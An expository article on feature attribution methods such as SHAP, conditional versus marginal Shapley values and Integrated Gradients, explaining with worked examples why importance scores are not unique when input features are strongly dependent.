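# Feature attribution when input features are strongly dependent: why importance scores are not unique

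## Attribution scores and dependent inputs

Feature attribution methods in machine learning explain a predictive model by giving each input, or feature, a score for its part in the model's output. A feature may be a patient's age, a pixel or a word. Part of the demand for such scores comes from regulation. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to the "right to explanation" in European data protection law and to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down. Scores are easiest to interpret when the features vary independently. When two features carry nearly the same information, many different sets of scores can fit the same model and data.

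### Local and global scores

The linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$ illustrates what attribution scores are meant to measure. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is a global attribution because it describes how the model responds to feature $i$ across all inputs. A local attribution explains a single prediction, and the obvious candidate is $\beta_i x_i$, the amount that feature $i$ adds to that prediction.

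The product $\beta_i x_i$ implicitly compares an input with one whose features are all zero. Chen and colleagues show this with a model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and women as 1, but −10 if the coding is reversed, even though the two versions of the model give identical predictions. The score changes because a gender value of zero means a man under the first coding and a woman under the second.

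Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees have no single coefficient per feature, so many methods compare the model's output with and without a feature. But a trained model usually needs a complete input, so removing blood pressure, for example, means someone has to choose what to put in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 published methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that each combines three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain (such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how to condense the results into one number per feature.

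### The value function

The standard way to express the rule for absent features is a value function $v(S)$, which defines the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as present. Three versions are common in the literature.

The simplest uses a baseline, a fixed reference input $x'$ such as a black image or the average patient. Present features keep their actual values and absent ones take the baseline's:

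$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. Marginal attribution, which many papers call interventional, replaces the single baseline with an average over the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

In practice one takes many rows of the dataset, copies their values into the absent columns whatever the present columns contain, and averages the outputs. Conditional attribution restricts the average to cases that agree with what is present:

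$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method in the field, and defined it with the conditional expectation. To make the computation manageable, they also offered an approximation that assumes independent features, which amounts to using the marginal expectation.

### The Shapley value

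A value function gives a number for every set of features, and attribution needs a number for every feature. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, makes the conversion. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. To find one employee's share, let the staff arrive one by one, note how much the profit rises when that employee comes in, and average the rise over all possible orders of arrival. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula is short:

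$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

Adding the two lines cancels everything except $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$, so the scores sum to the output minus a reference output. This property is called efficiency, or completeness in some papers.

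Suppose a model predicts delivery times in minutes as $f = 10 + 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is the distance in kilometres and $x_2$ the number of stops on the way. The average delivery covers 4 km with 1 stop, and distance and stops vary independently. We want to explain the prediction for a delivery of 6 km with 2 stops, which is 28 minutes. With neither feature present the value is the average prediction, 21. With only the distance present it is $10 + 12 + 3 = 25$, and with only the stops present $10 + 8 + 6 = 24$. The formula gives

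$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(25-21) + \tfrac12(28-24) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(24-21) + \tfrac12(28-25) = 3.$$

Distance accounts for 4 of the 7 minutes above the average, and stops for 3.

These are the marginal scores, and the conditional scores are the same. Knowing that a delivery covers 6 km does not change the expected number of stops, so both definitions fill the gap with the same distribution and all four values of $v$ coincide. This holds for any model with independent features. For a linear model, the result reduces to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, as Lundberg and Lee note. (They give the intercept as the reference output. That is correct only if the weighted means of the features sum to zero; here the intercept is 10 and the reference is 21.)

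Even when features are independent, one feature's score can depend on another feature's value. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) derives, for independent Gaussian features, that each score depends only on that feature's own value. This is true of additive models like the delivery example, but not of a model that multiplies its features. For $f = x_1 x_2$, where the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the formula gives $\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 + \mu_2)$, so the first feature's score also depends on the value of the second.

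Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency and three other properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists these three: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and scores add when value functions add. Applied papers often cite Shapley's theorem as the reason to trust the scores. The theorem guarantees unique scores for a given $v$, but it does not determine which $v$ to use.

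### Gradients, occlusion and permutation

Other families of methods take different routes. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small function on which it fails as a score: the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

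$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method satisfies efficiency. Integrating along any other smooth path between the two points would also satisfy it, but would split the total differently among the features. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and proves uniqueness under four sets of axioms. The scores also depend on the baseline $x'$. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where each feature gets ½ if the baseline is $(0,0)$, but the second feature gets the full score of 1 if the baseline is $(1,0)$.

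Occlusion, a cruder method, replaces one feature with a fixed value, often zero, and measures the change in the output. For the same product at $(1,1)$, zeroing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1 and the total is 2, twice the original output. Permutation importance, a global measure, shuffles one column of the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. SAGE, also global, applies the Shapley value to the error over the dataset. The following comparison of these methods with SHAP uses the scheme of Covert and colleagues.

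| Method | Filling for absent features | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | one prediction | remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation importance | marginal distribution | error over the dataset | remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP | conditional or marginal distribution | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional distribution | error over the dataset | Shapley value |

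For the delivery model, the choice of local method hardly matters. Integrated Gradients with the average delivery as its baseline also gives 4 and 3, as does occlusion if it replaces features with their averages instead of the usual zeros. The model is linear and its features are independent, which is about the easiest case for attribution.

### Dependence is wider than correlation

Two features are dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Correlation, in the usual sense, measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. Let $X_1$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $X_2 = X_1^2$. Then $X_1$ determines $X_2$, but their correlation is zero because the downward slope from −1 to 0 cancels the upward slope from 0 to 1.

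The dependence still affects attribution scores. For the model $f = x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1 and the average of $X_2$ is ⅔, so the scores must sum to ⅓. Marginal attribution gives all of it to $X_2$, since the model never uses $X_1$. Conditional attribution gives each feature ⅙, because $X_1 = 1$ already implies $X_2 = 1$. Checking the correlation first would have given an analyst no reason to expect this difference.

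Correlation does detect the dependence between a tumour's radius and its perimeter. A round tumour with a radius of 10 mm has a perimeter of about 63 mm, and either number can be calculated from the other. Real tumours have irregular outlines, so the perimeter adds a little information that the radius lacks. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two problems with such features. First, when features share information, it is hard to say which of them deserves the credit. Second, methods that shuffle or replace one feature break its link with the others. They might pair a radius of 10 mm with a perimeter of 126 mm, copied from a patient whose tumour is twice as wide. This is an off-distribution input, meaning a combination that hardly ever occurs in the data. The model never trained on anything like it, so its output there may be close to arbitrary.

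Dependent inputs can also come from different modalities (kinds of input such as audio, text or image), as a spoken sentence and its transcript do. The recording determines the words almost completely. The transcript limits the recording to those of the same sentence, but leaves open who spoke, how fast and in what tone. No single correlation coefficient can describe this dependence, because the recording consists of thousands of sound-pressure values and the transcript of a handful of words. If a model receives both and classifies the sentence as a complaint, it may have taken the words from either input, but any information about tone must have come from the audio.

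### Three sources of non-uniqueness

A slightly idealised version of the tumour example shows how attribution scores can differ. If every tumour is a perfect circle, and radius $r$ and perimeter $p$ are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then $r = p$ for every patient. A risk model that computes $2r$ outputs 2 for a patient with $r = p = 1$, compared with an average output of 0.

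Importance scores are not unique partly because methods define a feature's absence differently. For the same model and patient, marginal attribution gives the radius a score of 2 and the perimeter a score of 0, since the formula contains no $p$. Conditional attribution gives each a score of 1, since either measurement alone reveals the other. Researchers still dispute which definition to prefer.

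Scores also depend on the choice of model. Models that compute $2p$, $r + p$ and $5r - 3p$ agree with each other on every patient, but with absence defined marginally for all three, their scores for radius and perimeter are $(0, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(5, -3)$. More data on circular tumours would not help to choose among these models, because their predictions would still be identical. Real features are seldom exact copies, but scores can also differ between models that predict about equally well, known as a Rashomon set. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such models rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders.

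Even with the model fixed at $2r$ and absence defined conditionally, shared credit can be divided in different ways. The radius alone, the perimeter alone, and both together are each worth 2. Removing one feature at a time gives each a score of 0, because the remaining feature is still worth 2. Adding one feature at a time to an empty set gives each a score of 2. The Shapley value gives each a score of 1. Efficiency rules out the first two results, but it allows a rule that always credits the radius first, giving it 2 and the perimeter 0. The equal treatment requirement rules out that rule.

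Even rules that satisfy efficiency and treat features symmetrically can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input and so sets the minimum. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. The researchers call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. This disagreement comes from the interaction in the function and would remain if the features were independent. Dependence adds another source of disagreement, because it creates shared credit even when the model is a plain sum.

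### Estimation noise is a separate matter

The scores in the tumour example are all exact, but in applied work scores are estimates, and their errors can look like the disagreements above. An exact Shapley value requires $v$ for every subset of features, more than a million subsets for 20 features, so software usually samples some of the orders of arrival. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Conditional attribution can also leave almost no rows to average over. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, a height that hardly anyone else in the data shares exactly. One then has to fit an auxiliary model, whose own errors bias the scores. Molnar and colleagues point out that finite data add uncertainty too, since both the model and its explanation come from a sample.

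More computation, better auxiliary models and more data reduce these errors, but they only improve the estimate of the score that a given model, value function and division rule define. A larger sample will not turn the marginal scores $(2, 0)$ into the conditional scores $(1, 1)$. If a retrained model yields new scores and each model's own scores are accurate, the difference is not sampling error.

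Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for when two attribution methods disagree about a prediction. An analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's error against a run that uses more computation. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of this matches. By that standard, many reported conflicts between attribution methods are comparisons of different quantities.

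## One model, several scores: how to leave a feature out

Suppose a health risk score is a patient's body mass index (BMI), and the program also accepts the patient's weight but doesn't use it. With both inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, where $x_1$ is BMI and $x_2$ is weight. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is $\rho$. We know exactly how this model works, so if two methods give its features different scores, the difference must come from the methods.

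The Shapley formula for two features needs four values of $v$, and marginal and conditional attribution agree on three of them. With no features present, both give the average output, 0. With BMI present, alone or together with weight, both give $x_1$. They differ only when weight is present and BMI is absent. Marginal attribution then averages BMI over all patients, which gives 0. Conditional attribution averages it over patients of the same weight, and since heavier patients tend to have a higher BMI, the result is $\rho x_2$. The formula becomes

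$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[x_1 - 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[x_1 - v(\{2\})\big] = x_1 - \tfrac12 v(\{2\}),$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - 0\big] + \tfrac12\big[x_1 - x_1\big] = \tfrac12 v(\{2\}).$$

The marginal scores are therefore $(x_1, 0)$ and the conditional scores are $(x_1 - \rho x_2/2,\; \rho x_2/2)$. If $\rho = 0.9$ and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both measurements, the marginal scores are $(1, 0)$ and the conditional scores are $(0.55, 0.45)$.

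Other patients get stranger conditional scores. Someone with an average BMI and a weight one standard deviation above average gets $(-0.45, 0.45)$, although the model's output for this person equals the average output. Someone with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1.2$ gets $(0.46, 0.54)$, so the input the model doesn't use ranks first. This ranking occurs whenever $x_1/x_2$ lies between 0 and $\rho$, which has probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. At $\rho = 0.9$ that is 36% of patients, and the share approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1.

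Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for any linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with such inputs. The first is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\big),$$

and the second follows by swapping the subscripts. The extra term moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. It vanishes when $\beta_1 x_2 = \beta_2 x_1$, for example when the coefficients are equal and so are the two inputs. Marginal and conditional scores can thus agree for a particular patient even if the features are strongly correlated.

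### Credit for an ignored input

The 0.45 for weight is a mistake according to the view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The paper gives an example with two binary inputs that are always equal and a model that returns the first. Conditional attribution gives the second input a score of ¼ when both are 1 and −¼ when both are 0, while marginal attribution gives it 0 in both cases.

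Their argument separates the patient's actual weight from the number that someone types into the program. Weight and BMI are linked in a person, but the program takes them as two separate fields, so a user can change one without changing the other. To measure a field's effect on the output, one sets it to a value and lets the other fields vary as they do in the population. This is an intervention, written $do(X_S = x_S)$ in Judea Pearl's causal notation, and the expected output under it is exactly the marginal expectation. The calculation doesn't depend on whether weight causes BMI or the reverse, because its only causal assumption is that a program's inputs determine its output.

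Contrary to the usual account of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues argued that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was already the right quantity, and that better estimates of the conditional expectation made SHAP worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raise the same objection with real data. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of 442 diabetes patients using Lasso regression, which tends to set small coefficients to zero. Of ten features, the model kept only BMI, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement, but the seven discarded features still had nonzero conditional scores. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in a fairness review, such scores could lead a reviewer to believe that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. They prefer the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which gives unused features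 a score of zero.

One condition of Shapley's theorem gives zero credit to any feature that never changes the value function $v$, but a feature the model doesn't use can still change $v$. Weight never changes the model $f$, but it changes the conditional $v$ from 0 to $\rho x_2$. Janzing and colleagues point out, as does Rozenfeld, that the condition therefore holds for the value function but fails for the model.

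Rozenfeld adds a causal argument against conditional scores. For two features, conditional scores equal the average of two causal attributions, one that assumes $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and one that assumes the reverse. In the BMI example these are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, with average $(0.55, 0.45)$. He concludes that conditional attribution treats correlation as causation and "is fundamentally flawed". The arithmetic is right, but the same two attributions also result from adding the features in each of the two possible orders in the Shapley formula. An analyst who learns a patient's weight first and BMI second can revise a forecast of the model's output by 0.9 and then by 0.1 without believing that either measurement causes the other. The argument therefore works against causal interpretations of conditional scores, but not against other uses of them.

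### Inputs that hardly ever occur

Critics of marginal attribution object to the improbable rows it feeds to the model. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that methods which assume independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling algorithm for SHAP, to fill in absent features with values consistent with the present ones. For a linear model, whether the warning holds depends on which scores are taken as the target. The model $f(x) = x_1$ follows the same formula everywhere, so improbable inputs cause no problem, and the marginal scores $(1, 0)$ are wrong only if the conditional scores are the true ones. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional scores as true, while Janzing and colleagues deny that they are.

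The objection is stronger for flexible models. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal scores depend on how a model behaves away from the data manifold, the region of input space where real cases lie. Some inputs outside that region are rare and others are impossible. In Rozenfeld's example, a dataset records people's ages and whether they hold a driving licence, and randomly mixing the two columns produces licensed drivers under 16.

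*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which nearly every filled-in row is impossible. A dataset has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third that an analyst computed from them, $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. For a row with values 2, 3 and 6, marginal attribution evaluates the first two features alone by keeping 2 and 3 and copying $X_3$ from other rows, so the model receives inputs such as $(2, 3, -1)$. The explanation of an ordinary row then depends partly on how the model extrapolates to impossible ones.

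A dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate on a protected attribute when the input looks real, but switch to a harmless rule when it looks like one of Kernel SHAP's artificial rows. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the trick, because test data contain no artificial rows.

Rozenfeld, who defends marginal scores, considers extrapolation a practical problem that analysts can at least partly remedy. More data would help with rare combinations of feature values, but not with $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, because every sampled row satisfies that identity.

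### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

In Rozenfeld's summary, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes using marginal attribution to explain the model and conditional attribution to explore relationships in the data. In their later survey, Chen and colleagues describe these two aims as understanding a model's functional form and understanding its informational dependencies.

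The BMI model fits the proposal well. The marginal scores $(1, 0)$ show which input the program uses, which a programmer would need to know to debug it. The conditional scores show that weight carries information about the output. Chen and colleagues mention a similar result from a mortality model that did not use BMI as an input. Conditional attribution still gave BMI high importance because BMI varies with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

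The slogans are less accurate for other models, because marginal scores also depend on the data. Consider $f = x_1 x_2$ with the same two correlated inputs. The average output is $\rho$, and each feature's marginal Shapley value is $(x_1 x_2 - \rho)/2$. For a patient with both inputs at 1, each feature scores 0.5 if the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.05 if $\rho = 0.9$. The formula and the patient are the same in both cases, but the scores differ because they are measured relative to the average output, which depends on the population.

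Slack and colleagues' classifiers pose a more serious problem for marginal scores. These scores describe how a classifier behaves on all possible inputs, including artificial ones, but a person affected by the decision wants to know what it does with real applicants. Marginal scores are "true to the model" if the model means the whole function, but they can be badly wrong about the model's behaviour in use.

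Conditional scores depend on the model as well as the data. They explain a particular model's output, so if the model is poor, we can learn little from them about the disease or loan default it tries to predict. They also don't directly measure the information in a feature. In the BMI model, learning weight alone moves the expected output by 0.9, but learning it when BMI is already known moves the output by 0. Weight's score of 0.45 is the average of these two numbers and is harder to interpret than either.

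The choice between marginal and conditional scores matters most in practice in fairness reviews. Lenders who avoid asking about race can still discriminate through postcodes, a practice known as redlining. If a model uses postcode but not race, marginal attribution gives race a score of zero. Conditional attribution gives race credit if it and postcode are dependent. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for fairness reviews, while Sundararajan and Najmi consider it misleading. But conditional scores barely distinguish using a proxy from using the protected feature. At $\rho = 0.9$ and with both inputs at 1, a model that uses only $x_1$ gets $(0.55, 0.45)$ and a model that uses only $x_2$ gets $(0.45, 0.55)$. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would also need the marginal scores or a list of the model's inputs.

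### What a redundant column does

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". Marginal attribution evaluates the model on artificial rows. Conditional attribution requires the analyst to also model how the features are related, and its scores depend on which columns the analyst lists.

The second cost is easy to underestimate. Let a dataset contain weight twice, once in kilograms and once in pounds, and apply Kumar and colleagues' general formulas for a duplicated feature to the BMI model. BMI arrives first in a third of the possible orders and then adds 1. In the remaining orders at least one weight column is already present, and BMI adds only 0.1. Its score is

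$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13(1) + \tfrac23(0.1) = 0.4,$$

and each weight column gets 0.3. Before the duplication BMI led by 0.55 to 0.45. Now the two weight columns together have 0.6, although the model uses neither of them. With nine copies of weight the score of BMI would fall to 0.19. The marginal score of BMI is 1 throughout.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if a sensitive feature and a non-sensitive one always coincide, two auditors who disagree about whether to list both will publish different importance scores for the same function. One proposed solution gives all the credit to whichever feature causes the other, but this requires causal knowledge that is rarely available in practice.

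### Restricting the artificial rows

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise (two of them had also written the 2019 paper against conditional scores). Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in absent features as marginal attribution does but discards every artificial row that falls outside a region $\mathcal Z$ of plausible inputs. If the analyst considers only the program's inputs and ignores causal links between real-world features, the value function is

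$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal Z\big],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ comes from the marginal distribution. The region can contain all points whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that holds a given share of the data. In practice one trains a classifier to recognise plausible rows and averages the model's output over the rows that pass. A model's behaviour outside $\mathcal Z$ then has no effect on the scores.

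In the BMI model, the scores depend on the choice of $\mathcal Z$. Let $\mathcal Z$ contain all patients whose BMI and weight differ by less than one standard deviation, which covers about 97% of patients at $\rho = 0.9$. For the patient with both values at 1, the permitted BMI values run from 0 to 2 when only weight is present. Their average is 0.72, which gives scores of $(0.64, 0.36)$ for BMI and weight. If the limit is three standard deviations, the average falls to 0.06 and the scores become $(0.97, 0.03)$. Both regions contain almost every real patient, but weight, which the model does not use, gets twelve times as much credit under the narrower limit.

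Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and measure it on simulated data. They used the model $f(x) = x_1$ with $\rho = 0.85$ and counted how many of 500 points had the unused feature, $x_2$, ranked first by each method. Conditional attribution ranked it first for more than 30% of points, consistent with the predicted value of $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, or 32%. ManifoldShap did so for 4%, and interventional Shapley values, of which marginal scores are a special case, never did. They then added $5x_2$ to the model outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data. With this change, interventional Shapley values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

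They also repeated Slack and colleagues' deception on criminal justice records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. The model used only race for realistic inputs and only two invented columns for the rest. Marginal attribution ranked an invented column first more often than race. Conditional attribution did the same, because the researchers had deliberately made the invented columns correlate with race. ManifoldShap never ranked an invented column first and ranked race first for most defendants. This test favours ManifoldShap, however, because the same classifier of plausible rows determined both when the model switched to the invented columns and which inputs ManifoldShap excluded. An auditor facing a real deception would not know which inputs the developer had treated as realistic.

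### Gradient methods face the same choice

Integrated Gradients has no explicit rule for absent features, but it implicitly makes the same choice as marginal attribution. For the BMI model with the average patient as baseline, both methods give $(x_1, 0)$. They agree because Integrated Gradients uses partial derivatives, which measure how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If two inputs are exact copies of each other, the data never contain such a change.

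The user must still choose a baseline and a path. Sarpong and Commey list all-zero inputs, the population mean, random training examples, blurred images and paraphrased sentences among the baselines in use. Some variants replace the straight line with a path that adapts to the model or one that a generative model supplies. For $f = x_1 x_2$ and the patient with both inputs at 1, the straight line from the average patient gives each feature ½. A path that raises BMI first and weight second gives $(0, 1)$, because the product stays at zero until weight begins to rise.

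Dependence gives some reason to prefer the straight line here. At $\rho = 0.9$, the line passes through patients whose BMI and weight rise together, while the other path turns at a patient with a high BMI and an average weight, about two standard deviations from the expected weight. This reason does not apply to every kind of input. The midpoint between an all-black baseline and a photograph is a darkened photograph, and the midpoint between 0 and 1 on a yes-or-no feature is a value that no record contains.

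Redundancy causes trouble of its own. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, give each feature $i$ a dial $w_i$ that moves it from its baseline value at 0 to its actual value at 1. They call $t$ features redundant if the model's output depends on them only through the highest of their dials:

$$g(w_1, \dots, w_n) = h\big(\max\{w_1, \dots, w_t\},\, w_{t+1}, \dots, w_n\big).$$

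According to their lemma, Integrated Gradients gives the $t$ features equal scores when all dials start at zero. All dials stay equal along the straight line, and the maximum has no unique derivative at a tie, so the result depends on the software splitting ties evenly.

Suppose the output is $0.9\max\{w_1, w_2, w_3\} + 0.06\,w_4 + 0.04\,w_5$. The scores are 0.3 for each of the first three features, 0.06 for the fourth and 0.04 for the fifth. An analyst who keeps the top three features keeps three copies of one feature and recovers an output of 0.9. One copy together with features 4 and 5 would recover the whole output of 1. If there were 20 copies, each would score 0.045, and the fourth feature would rank first even though it contributes a fifteenth as much as the copies do together.

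The lemma concerns redundancy in the model, meaning that any one copy is enough to produce the effect. Two columns can hold identical values in every row without being redundant in this sense. If BMI appeared twice in the data and the model used only the first column, Integrated Gradients would give that column all the credit for BMI and the copy none.

Axiotis and colleagues propose running Integrated Gradients in rounds. After each round, the algorithm fixes the top-scoring features at their actual values and recomputes the scores of the rest. If several features are copies of one another, fixing one means the others add nothing and score zero. The researchers tested the method on 1,466 photographs by keeping only the highest-ranked pixel values and measuring the probability an image classifier still gave its original answer. Averaged over all numbers of retained features, that probability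 was 0.85 for the new method and 0.26 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The algorithm is designed to find a small set of features that preserves the output, which is also what this test measures. The researchers note that the method does not suit someone who wants redundant features to get equal scores. When copies are tied, the choice of which to fix first is arbitrary, so a score of zero for the others does not mean that the model could not have relied on them.

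### Estimating conditional scores

Marginal expectations are easy to estimate by copying values for the absent features from other rows. Conditional expectations require a distribution of the absent features for every possible set of present ones, and ten features have 1,024 such sets. One approach is to average over rows that match the case on its present features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this gives all features equal scores if the features are continuous and no two rows share a value. The only row that matches is then the case itself, so every non-empty set of features has the same value as the full set.

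For the BMI model, this estimate is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the patient at $(1, 1)$, whatever the correlation. If BMI and weight were independent, the correct conditional scores would be $(1, 0)$, so the equal split would wrongly suggest a strong dependence. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise produced an equal split across all ten features. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over near matches instead, but limits of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different scores, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

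Chen and colleagues compare several other approaches.

| Estimator | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Near matches | averages over rows close to the case | few rows match on many features; "close" needs a definition |
| Gaussian or similar distribution | computes the conditional distribution from a formula | biased if the data have a different shape |
| Generative model | draws plausible values for the absent features | hard to check for every set of features |
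| Surrogate model | predicts the original model's output from incomplete inputs | needs a second model, whose errors enter the scores |
| Training with missing inputs | teaches the original model to accept gaps | cannot explain a model after ordinary training |
| Separate models | trains a new model for each set of features | expensive, and no longer explains the original model |

The Gaussian approach fails badly on dependence that correlation does not capture. In the earlier example with $X_2 = X_1^2$ and the model $f = x_2$, the exact conditional scores at $(1,1)$ were ⅙ each. A Gaussian fitted to those data has zero correlation, which makes the features independent under it, so the approach gives the marginal scores, $(0, ⅓)$.

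Chen and colleagues favour generative and surrogate models, both of which Frye and colleagues developed for this purpose. Other researchers can reuse a generative model for any model of the same data. A surrogate needs only one evaluation per set of features and was more accurate in Frye and colleagues' experiments, but Taufiq and colleagues reply that training a surrogate is harder than training the original model. Frye and colleagues suggest ranking such estimators by how closely they predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Even a perfect estimator would make errors on that test, because the present features do not fully determine the output. The expected size of those errors is known only for simulated data.

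A program may compute something different from its stated definition. Kernel SHAP is one example, because it uses a marginal approximation. Kumar and colleagues describe another in Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees. One version of it estimated conditional expectations from the number of training rows that reached each branch. A tree holds no information about a feature it never splits on, so this version could not give credit to an unused feature such as weight. For the BMI model, both programs would report approximately $(1, 0)$, although their stated definition implies $(0.55, 0.45)$.

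## Models that agree on the data but not in their scores

Suppose a greenhouse has two thermometers, and a model predicts plant growth from their readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and from an unrelated feature, $x_3$. Each reading is the true temperature plus a small independent error with standard deviation $\delta$. All three features average zero, and the true temperature has a standard deviation of 1. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, analyse a family of models for features like these:

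$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3.$$

The model $f_0$ weights the thermometers equally, while $f_1$ doubles the weight on the first and does not use the second. Their predictions differ by $x_1 - x_2$. The true temperature cancels, so the root-mean-square difference is only $\sqrt2\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this is 0.014, while the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of at least 2.

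The table shows both kinds of Shapley score for a day when the thermometers read 1.01 and 0.99 and $x_3 = 0$. Each pair gives the first thermometer's score, then the second's.

| $\alpha$ | Prediction | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | (0, 1.98) | (1.01, 0.97) |
| 0 | 2.00 | (1.01, 0.99) | (1.02, 0.98) |
| 1 | 2.02 | (2.02, 0) | (1.03, 0.99) |
| 2 | 2.04 | (3.03, −0.99) | (1.04, 1.00) |

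The marginal scores are the coefficients times the readings, so they change as fast as $\alpha$ does. Miroshnikov and colleagues vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ goes above 1, the second thermometer's score changes sign, although the predictions hardly change. The conditional scores stay close to 1 throughout.

The differences between the four models matter if a thermometer breaks. If the second thermometer sticks at 0, the prediction of $f_0$ drops from 2.00 to 1.01, that of $f_1$ stays at 2.02, and that of $f_2$ rises to 3.03. The marginal scores give exactly these changes, while the conditional scores do not reveal them. But as long as both thermometers work, the data provide almost no basis for choosing between the models.

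### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), varying feature scores were already part of his original discussion. The Rashomon set collects all models in a class $\mathcal F$ whose expected loss $L$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best model's:

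$$R(\tau) = \{f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \tau\}.$$

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) credits the concept to Fisher and colleagues (2019). Some authors define it using the loss on the training data instead of on new data.

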